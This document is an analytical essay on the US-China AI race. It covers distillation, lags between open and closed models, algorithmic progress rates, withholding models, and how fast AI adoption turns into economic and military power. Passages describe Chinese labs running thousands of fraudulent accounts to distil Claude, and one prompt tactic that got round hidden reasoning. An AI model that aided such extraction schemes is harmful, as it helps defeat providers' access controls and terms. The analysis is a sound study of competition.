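Companies can do much of their copying without spies. The AI Futures Project points out that a company can learn a lot by talking to a rival's model, reading the papers about it or hiring the people who built it. The group thinks this copying explains why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another.

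Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps rivals copy it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although it knew only the broad outline of the design. The copy scored about 80 on a test where the original scored 90, and used roughly half the compute.

Epoch AI still doubts that knowledge can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a laboratory that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would meanwhile keep improving. The leader can also copy the follower's ideas. Followers still have to run experiments, and MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on compute for these than for final training runs.

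Open release currently helps American companies too, because many of the best open models are Chinese. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones. But Chinese companies may be growing more cautious about open release, and Anthropic reports that they seem to be keeping their best models private. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said in August it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

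A rival that gets a model for free still needs chips to run it, so a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many copies.

### The fast follower's shortcut

Parker Whitfill, who also tried to measure the compute bottleneck, has questioned whether recursive self-improvement would protect a lead. If OpenAI trained GPT-6, which trained GPT-7, which trained GPT-8, a rival could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The rival would then be ahead of OpenAI and would have spent far less on research, because it never had to develop the earlier models.

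This requires access to GPT-8. Companies generally forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones, but Lambert says they have largely failed to enforce the rule. Enforcement is also difficult. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that spread their requests over many fraudulent accounts and replace any account the company bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

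But the shortcut saves more money than time. OpenAI also has GPT-8, probably before anyone else, and can start work on GPT-9 immediately. If the follower copies the leader's software perfectly, A is 1, and the formula for research input reduces to c, the follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's. A follower with a tenth of the chips therefore does a tenth as much research, whatever the value of ρ. If the leader makes a year of ordinary progress in a month, that follower makes about five weeks' worth in the same month.

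If a follower can copy the leader's methods and models perfectly, chips become more important because they are the main difference left between the two. Copying helps a follower with few chips stay competitive, but it could let a follower with more chips than the leader win.

A follower that rents access to GPT-8 instead of stealing it faces less of a chip shortage, because the model runs on the leader's chips. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for any laboratory that can't get enough chips. Anthropic also complains that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own research. The leader can respond by limiting outsiders' use of its best models.

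A leader can also hide its model's reasoning and show only the answers, which are less useful for training. Google started hiding Gemini's reasoning, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely cause. Followers have found partial ways around this. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind finished answers and write it out step by step.

The leader's safest option is to use its best general model only internally. It could then sell weaker models, narrow tools or the results of the AI's work.

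### What it costs to keep a model back

Withholding a model can be expensive. Anthropic reportedly had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it had kept its newest model to itself and lost a quarter of that revenue to competitors, it would have lost about $2.8 billion after subtracting the costs of serving and attracting those customers, based on its margins from the first half of the year. That would have been enough to buy 70,000 chips at $40,000 each. Anthropic could have moved the chips that served those customers to research, but this would have added only about $0.6 billion of compute.

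How much a company loses by withholding its best model depends on how far ahead it is. If its lead is seven weeks, customers can soon get something just as good elsewhere, whereas a company with a two-year lead can sell a year-old model and still have the best product on the market. Withholding therefore costs most when companies are close together, as they are now. A company that pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion could hide its best models at little cost.

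Companies can already partly restrict access to their models, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Lambert had argued earlier that no leading laboratory would soon stop selling API access to its models, because this access is a basic part of the business. His prediction could still hold if companies restrict their newest model for a while and keep selling the older ones.

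It is also unclear how much such restrictions would hurt Chinese laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for those that rely on distillation, which are mostly independent. Large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude.

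| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, payment patterns and other technical records. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which is the behaviour Whitfill's objection predicts.

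Anthropic concluded that these laboratories' rapid progress depended in significant part on American models. It also argued that chip controls would limit distillation on this scale, which requires advanced chips. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and its figures measure how much data the laboratories collected, not how much their models improved.

Lambert replied that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on a new model. He estimated that the other two campaigns produced 150–400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while his own team had used 20 billion in a comparable stage of training. That much data could noticeably improve a model, but he didn't think it was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' success.

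His main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and learns from its successes and failures. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace them. Producing these attempts uses most of the compute in this kind of training, and the follower has to supply that compute itself.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert later added that distillation mainly helps at the start, when a laboratory is teaching its model an unfamiliar kind of task. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and he expects the benefit to shrink as reinforcement learning grows. He also thinks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 appeared too late to have been used to train the leading Chinese models of mid-2026. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren Millidge (2026) similarly accepts that distilled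 data is a useful starting point but doubts that losing it would greatly slow Chinese laboratories.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding lists Anthropic's claim among seven assumptions he considers unfounded. On distillation, he refers readers to Lambert's warning that a broad crackdown could hurt American developers. He also questions whether Anthropic should complain after it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. These are reasonable objections to Anthropic's policy and its standing to complain, but they don't show how much the Chinese models gained from distillation.

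Distillation also happens outside China. When asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly", according to Lambert.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. Narrow skills are easier to transfer. When DeepSeek used R1 to train a model about a fifth of its size, the smaller model scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%, but 49% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%.

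Relying on distillation may also keep a follower behind. Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that Chinese companies that depend on it will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. If so, blocking distillation would help the United States in the short run but might help China later. The argument resembles the one about export controls and Chinese chipmaking, and nobody has measured either effect.

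### How far behind the followers are

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Open models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones because some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American, but the two groups overlap heavily.

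Other tests give somewhat longer lags. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4–7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6–10 months. In a broader assessment, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly in photographs.

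| Test | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best open models | 4 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI's cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, open models | About 7 months |

A four-month lag means that a closed model reached the level open models have reached now four months ago. It doesn't mean that open models will match today's best model in four months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was almost eight points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro when both came out in April 2026. In the same data, the top score had risen by about nine points in the previous eight months, so at that pace it would take about seven months to gain eight points.

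Public tests may also understate how far followers lag, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, which may lower the models' scores. A true lag of four to eight months would be consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months for Chinese laboratories.

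The lag also varies over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, its rivals work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next advance. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on important tests. The release shows how quickly an estimate of the gap can become outdated, though it doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because the tests were not limited to cyber capabilities.

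Open models may also be cheaper to use. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open models AISI tested cost much less to run than closed ones of similar ability. Lower running costs would help a follower with few chips run more copies.

### How fast the training bill falls

A follower can also wait. Better methods and data keep reducing the training compute needed to match an older model, so a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can eventually reproduce the leader's current models.

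Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that put it at three- to fourfold a year. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, proposed 16- to 60-fold in the institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Epoch AI guesses tenfold, with a range of 2- to 50-fold, in its article on the drivers of AI progress.

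The table shows how long it would take at each rate before a fraction of the original compute was enough.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Until a third is enough | Until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. The standard estimate of threefold covers 2012–2023 and only the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. MIRI's covers 2023–2025 and includes later stages, such as the training that produced reasoning models. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed MIRI's method but agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up.

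The higher estimates also include some of the benefits of copying, because a company that distils a model counts only its own training compute, not the teacher's. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an older small language model. It kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, but only because the teacher already existed. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to match existing capabilities without helping anyone exceed them.

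Finally, the method can produce absurd numbers when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. If that counted as a month of progress, the compute needed would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year. More likely, OpenAI was better than xAI at using its chips. Newer models may also be better trained for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. The statistical models behind some lower estimates have problems too, since they assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date.

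The lags measured in 2026 fit the higher rates better. At a rate of threefold a year, even a laboratory with a third of the leader's training compute would be a year behind. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 matched a Claude model that was three months older and had used about eight times as much compute. But this comparison is between two different companies, and followers' compute keeps growing, which shortens their lag whatever the rate.

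These rates can also be used to estimate how much time a leader could gain by preventing distillation. If distillation saves a follower a factor of three, losing it would delay the follower by about six months at tenfold a year and about three months at 60-fold. Anthropic's forecast of a 12- to 24-month American lead also depends on tighter chip controls.

### Models that rivals never see

Tests like these compare the dates on which companies release their models. The real gap between two laboratories depends on what each has inside:

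internal gap = gap between releases + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose a follower releases its model four months after the leader's. If the leader had used its model internally for five months before release and the follower had waited only one month to release its own, the follower was eight months behind. At ten times today's speed of research, that would be almost seven years of ordinary progress.

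Companies may delay releases for safety reasons as well. OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model in September 2026, so rivals could not distil it, whether or not OpenAI kept using it internally. Chinese laboratories can also keep models secret, so the true gap could be smaller than it looks.

Rivals can copy a leader quickly today because employees change jobs, research is published and anyone can buy access to the models. If AI did most of the research, fewer people would know how the newest system worked, so rivals would learn less by hiring them. The leader could also stop publishing and keep its best models to itself. If the leader were progressing at ten times the ordinary pace, a follower that needed three months for a training run would end up two and a half years of ordinary progress behind, even if the method leaked on the first day.

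Strict secrecy can also slow the leader down. The AI Futures Project expects that if a government moved researchers to a military base and banned their phones, many would quit. Their absence would matter less once AI did most of the work, but by then the leader might already have lost months. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory that cuts itself off from others may even stop accelerating.

Secrecy could also make thieves more interested in the weights themselves. Today, stolen weights give the thief a product that will be out of date within months. During an intelligence explosion, they would provide an automated research staff and save the thief the training run, but the number of researchers would still depend on the thief's chips. If China stole an American system when it had a seventh of America's compute, it could run about a seventh as many researchers as the United States, whereas if it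 had already built more compute than the United States, it could run more.

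## How fast capability becomes economic and military power

Chips also limit what a country can do with AI outside the laboratory, but chips alone are not enough. A hospital that buys access to the world's best model still has to connect it to patient records, decide who checks its advice and retrain its staff. An army has to fit the model into its radios, vehicles and chain of command. Physical work requires building robots and factories. A country that has done all this with a slightly weaker model may get more out of AI than a rival that has a better model but hasn't.

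If turning AI capability into economic and military power takes weeks, the leader in AI research can do it before anyone catches up, but if it takes decades, followers have time to obtain similar AI and build the chips to run it.

### Why the inventor may not gain the most

*Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) reviews Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which argues that long-run growth depends on how widely a country uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across its economy. Ding disputes the view of many scholars that great powers rose by dominating a few new industries early.

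*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has many uses and works best in combination with other inventions. The need for other inventions explains much of the delay before such a technology produces large gains. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came only after factories gave each machine its own motor, which meant replacing the whole system of shafts and belts.

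Ding's example of a country that invented a great deal but used little of it is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. It launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), a short essay by Ding for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, recounts a comparison of countries across nine areas of technology that ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. In 1969 the CIA found no major branch of Soviet industry where the average technology in use was as good as in the United States or Western Europe. Soviet productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, and forecasts that the country would become a technological giant turned out to be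 wrong.

The Soviet case shows that counting inventions can mislead. It is weaker evidence that slow adoption caused the decline, because central planning may have caused both. The Soviet Union also remained a military superpower for two more decades, with a nuclear arsenal comparable to America's. A country can evidently concentrate its best technology in a few weapons while most of its factories fall behind. Ding (2023) told the Senate's intelligence committee that his argument mainly concerns economic competition and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

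Ding and Dafoe apply the idea to armed forces, using electricity as their example. The dynamo of 1871 and the steam turbine generator of 1884 helped make electricity useful for many purposes. Electricity played a notable role in the First World War, and its military uses kept spreading through the 1920s and 1930s. Armies and navies used it for radio, searchlights, submarine engines and aiming guns, and it also raised the output of the factories that supplied them.

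Russia's forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia had too few electrical companies and engineers to electrify its forces as thoroughly as Britain did. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe think general-purpose technologies such as electricity often widen military gaps, since a military depends on civilian industry for almost every application. Other scholars had expected these technologies to narrow the gaps, because private companies develop them and sell them to anyone. Given that dependence on civilian industry, slow adoption helps only the followers that can use the time to build an industry around the technology.

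### Weeks or decades

Anthropic expects military adoption of AI to be much faster. The company wrote in its May 2026 policy paper that when a new model becomes able to coordinate a swarm of drones or find weaknesses in software, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". Anthropic's best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in a month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. The company also reports that China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate unmanned vehicles.

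Ding replied in ChinAI that electrification took decades to transform armed forces, and that its main effects were in communications, transport and logistics, which attract less attention than drone swarms. He traced Anthropic's "weeks" to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing new equipment had shrunk to weeks. Ding thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there, and that engineers still have many problems to solve before drones that use AI can work at scale.

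The two sides are partly describing different things. An army that already has thousands of drones with suitable onboard computers may be able to install a better model in weeks. Acquiring the drones, training operators and rewriting tactics takes longer. Ukraine had also been at war for years, which gave its forces unusually strong reasons to change.

Cyber operations are the best case for Anthropic's view because they require no new factories. Firefox's engineers can fix a flaw and send the repair to users over the internet, but a power company with twenty-year-old control equipment may need years to do the same. During that time, an attacker with the better model would have an advantage without having to reorganise much.

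Ding accepts that recursive self-improvement might make AI spread faster than earlier technologies. One reader of his book complained that he dismissed this possibility after one sentence. The complaint has some merit. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but a sufficiently capable AI system might do much of the work of its own adoption by planning a company's reorganisation, writing the software that connects it to old databases and training the staff.

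Ding cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up the AI's poor code. Their job changed from programming to monitoring the AI agents and designing the agents' working environment and incentives. Ding asks how long such changes would take across a whole economy or military.

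The experiment can also support the opposite conclusion. The team did reorganise itself, and better models may leave less to clean up. However, OpenAI's engineers are not typical users. A court, a school or a nuclear power station can't change its procedures based only on a model's advice, and laws and safety tests take time for good reasons.

Slow adoption in the economy also wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. AI research happens at a few companies that adopt new models faster than anyone else, so it could accelerate for years while most hospitals and factories still used older systems. The AI available to firms would then be far better than today's, so today's adoption rates would be a poor guide to whether they would adopt it.

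### What firms do with AI today

About 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026, according to a regular US Census Bureau survey. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant are left. If we fit the simplest such curve to these two figures, half of firms would use AI by the end of 2029 and 90% by late 2035. Two figures are far too few for a forecast, but they suggest that even basic use may take about a decade to become nearly universal.

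The survey counts firms, so a company where one person uses a chatbot to write emails counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Widespread use may therefore come well before a large effect on output.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users who want it. If output lags this way even in one of the occupations that AI helps most, a large gain in model capability may for some time bring only a modest gain in economic output.

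### Whether China adopts faster or slower

Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that most assessments of China give too much weight to new inventions and too little to their use. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he reports that China ranked 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States, on an index of how widely people can access and use information technology. He also reports that in 2020–21 China had 29 universities that could train AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States. A university counted if at least one of its researchers had published a paper at a leading AI conference.

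Cloud computing is a closer parallel to AI, since companies use most AI models over the cloud. China has large cloud providers such as Alibaba, but according to Ding its businesses adopt cloud services at half the American rate. ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China's Cloud* offers some reasons. Labour is cheap in China, so a firm can hire more people when an American firm might buy software. Many Chinese firms also lack the orderly data and standard procedures that cloud software requires. A 2014 McKinsey report found that Chinese firms spent 2% of revenue on information technology, half the global average. An essay in China Leadership Monitor also cites regulation and a shortage of skilled AI workers as obstacles.

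This evidence is dated and measures the use of AI only indirectly. The university figures are from before ChatGPT, and they count institutions, so a large engineering school counts the same as a small one. Some of the obstacles may also matter less for AI than they did for earlier software. A language model can work with messy documents that an ordinary database can't handle, and a firm that never bought the old software has less to replace. Ding himself notes that latecomers sometimes adopt a technology faster than its pioneers.

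Robots are the clearest exception to his account. He lists them among the technologies that Chinese firms have been slow to adopt, but according to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world's total and over eight times as many as the United States. The difference per worker is much smaller because China has far more factory workers, but by these figures China is not slow to automate its factories.

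The evidence suggests that China adopts new technology quickly in manufacturing and where the state or a few large companies make the decision, as with high-speed rail and mobile payments. It adopts more slowly where millions of ordinary businesses have to reorganise their office work. If AI follows this pattern, it would raise China's industrial output sooner than its office productivity, even though office work makes up much of what today's models can do.

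### Chips for everyday use

Once people want to use AI, the number of chips limits how much of it they can use. Suppose one H100 could run ten AI office workers at once. China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could then run 20 million of them, in a country with more than 700 million human workers. The United States, with around 12 million H100-equivalents, could run 120 million, not far below its number of human workers. China has about four times as many people, so an American lead of seven to one in total compute is almost thirty to one per person.

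Neither country could use all its chips this way, because its laboratories need some for research. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* quotes Erich Grunewald, the researcher who disputed how fast China could catch up in chipmaking, as saying that American companies have more compute for deployment. He added that Chinese researchers are very good at getting results from scarce hardware but still feel the shortage.

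China can reduce its disadvantage by using models that need less compute per task and by putting a larger share of its chips to everyday use. Suppose the United States has seven units of compute and devotes half to everyday use, while China has one unit and devotes 80%. The United States then has 3.5 units in use to China's 0.8, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. If the Chinese models are weaker but need only a third as much compute per task, the ratio of tasks completed falls to about 1.5 to 1. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that open models cost less to run than closed ones of similar ability makes such a saving more plausible. The gap between Chinese and Nvidia chips is also smaller in running finished models than in raw computing power.

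Running many copies of weaker models only helps with tasks those models can do. A factory gains little from a better model if an older one already inspects its parts reliably. But an engineering firm that needs to design a jet engine won't be helped by ten million copies of a model that can't design one.

The shortage of chips also matters less while few firms use AI heavily. A country gains nothing from spare chips until its companies are ready to use AI, and gains little from that readiness if they lack chips. Similarly, in RAND's model, the leader learns only from as much AI use as its hardware can support. As adoption spreads, a lack of chips will hold back more countries, and it may hold back China well before the United States.

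### China's bet on applications

Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy that observers call "fast follow", which divides the competition into chips, models and applications. On this account, China expects to take ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it will accept models one or two years behind America's, use smuggled chips and stolen techniques to keep the gap from growing to four or five years, and focus on applications. China could still come out ahead if its equivalent of GPT-6 helps to run schools, factories and drones while America's GPT-7 only answers questions in a data centre.

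The description relies mostly on personal conversations, so it is better evidence of what well-informed outsiders believe than of what Chinese leaders have decided. But it fits China's strength in manufacturing and Beijing's AI+ Initiative, which gives high priority to bringing AI into the economy and the state. America has its own obstacles. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2024 Colorado law that required institutions using AI for decisions to assess every year whether the systems discriminate, which burdens small companies far more than giant ones.

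Ding doubts that the military part of the strategy will work. He thinks the US military probably leads the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing. In forthcoming research, he finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between its military and civilian industry. If he is right, China may be better at building drones than at spreading AI through the rest of its armed forces.

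Astral Codex Ten also claims that the Chinese don't really believe in recursive self-improvement, with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as a notable exception. A country that believed in it would worry more about being a year or two behind, since the leader might reach superintelligence in that time. More recent statements from Chinese companies and universities make such a general claim hard to defend.

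In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published a plan for what they called "the last AI built by humans". In the first of its five stages, AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It later chooses how to improve itself and what new information it needs, and in the last stage it keeps improving its own methods of improvement. According to CNA, the researchers argue that automating parts of AI research could become a competitive advantage and reduce the cost of building models. Lower costs would especially appeal to laboratories that are short of chips.

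In the same month, the AI company Z.ai said it would spend about 60% of the proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round, or up to $3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system". MiniMax had reported earlier in the year that one of its models could update its memory and develop new skills while running training experiments.

Much of this work is still modest. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's ASI-Evolve system designs and tests changes to AI models. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that it improved one component by 0.97 points on a standard test, compared with 0.34 for a human design. One of its researchers said people still propose the aims and core ideas. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the five-stage plan gives no dates, and that the researchers who proposed it warn that the compute needed to develop and test each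 new system could outweigh the benefit. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself is "nonsense", partly because progress also depends on hardware and real-world tests.

These statements come from companies and researchers, and Chinese leaders may still care more about factories. The government's view matters because Chinese AI companies are much poorer than American ones and would need its help to build data centres on the same scale. Compute is also scarce, so whatever a Chinese laboratory reserves for self-improvement leaves less for the schools and factories at the centre of the strategy.

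### What slow adoption does to the timing argument

If power comes from using AI widely, each actor's share of compute matters both when AI takes over most AI research and some years later, once firms and armed forces have learned to use the new systems.

Suppose the takeover happens in 2028. The table shows how the American lead in compute, seven to one in 2026, would change under two forecasts. In the first, the lead keeps shrinking at the rate that Europe 2031 expects until 2031. The second follows Astral Codex Ten's guess that China can seriously compete on compute by about 2035, which the calculation treats as the two countries having equal compute that year. The calculation assumes that the ratio changes by the same factor every year.

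| Years until wide use | Date | US to China, slow catch-up | US to China, level in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2028 | 5.9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 2030 | 5 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 2033 | 3.9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 2038 | 2.6 to 1 | 1 to 1.9 |

If the economy takes two years to respond after AI takes over research, the United States has far more chips under either forecast, but if it takes ten, which country has more depends on Chinese chipmaking. AI takes over research on the same date in every row, so an early date favours the United States less if the economy needs a decade to respond.

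The extra time that slow adoption gives China helps it less if AI research accelerates in the meantime. In ten years of automated research, the leader could develop systems that are much easier to adopt, or that help it design better chips and build factories faster. Slow adoption helps a follower most when the follower can also copy the leader's models, or when the acceleration ends soon.

Ding points out that slow adoption also gives more weight to the long-run risks of export controls. But while the controls work, they slow adoption as well as research, because they leave Chinese firms and armed forces with fewer chips for everyday use. The longer adoption takes, the more it matters whether the controls still work late in that period.

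Once ordinary businesses are using AI, the price of chips may matter as much as their number. A laboratory racing to automate its research might pay almost any price, but a hospital or car factory that runs AI all day needs the benefits to justify the cost. Astral Codex Ten puts Nvidia's profit margin on advanced chips at 90%, which means that customers pay ten times what the chips cost to make. If China made equally good chips and sold them at close to cost, its firms would get up to ten times as much compute for the same money. Competition from Google's and Amazon's own chips could force American prices down before that happens.
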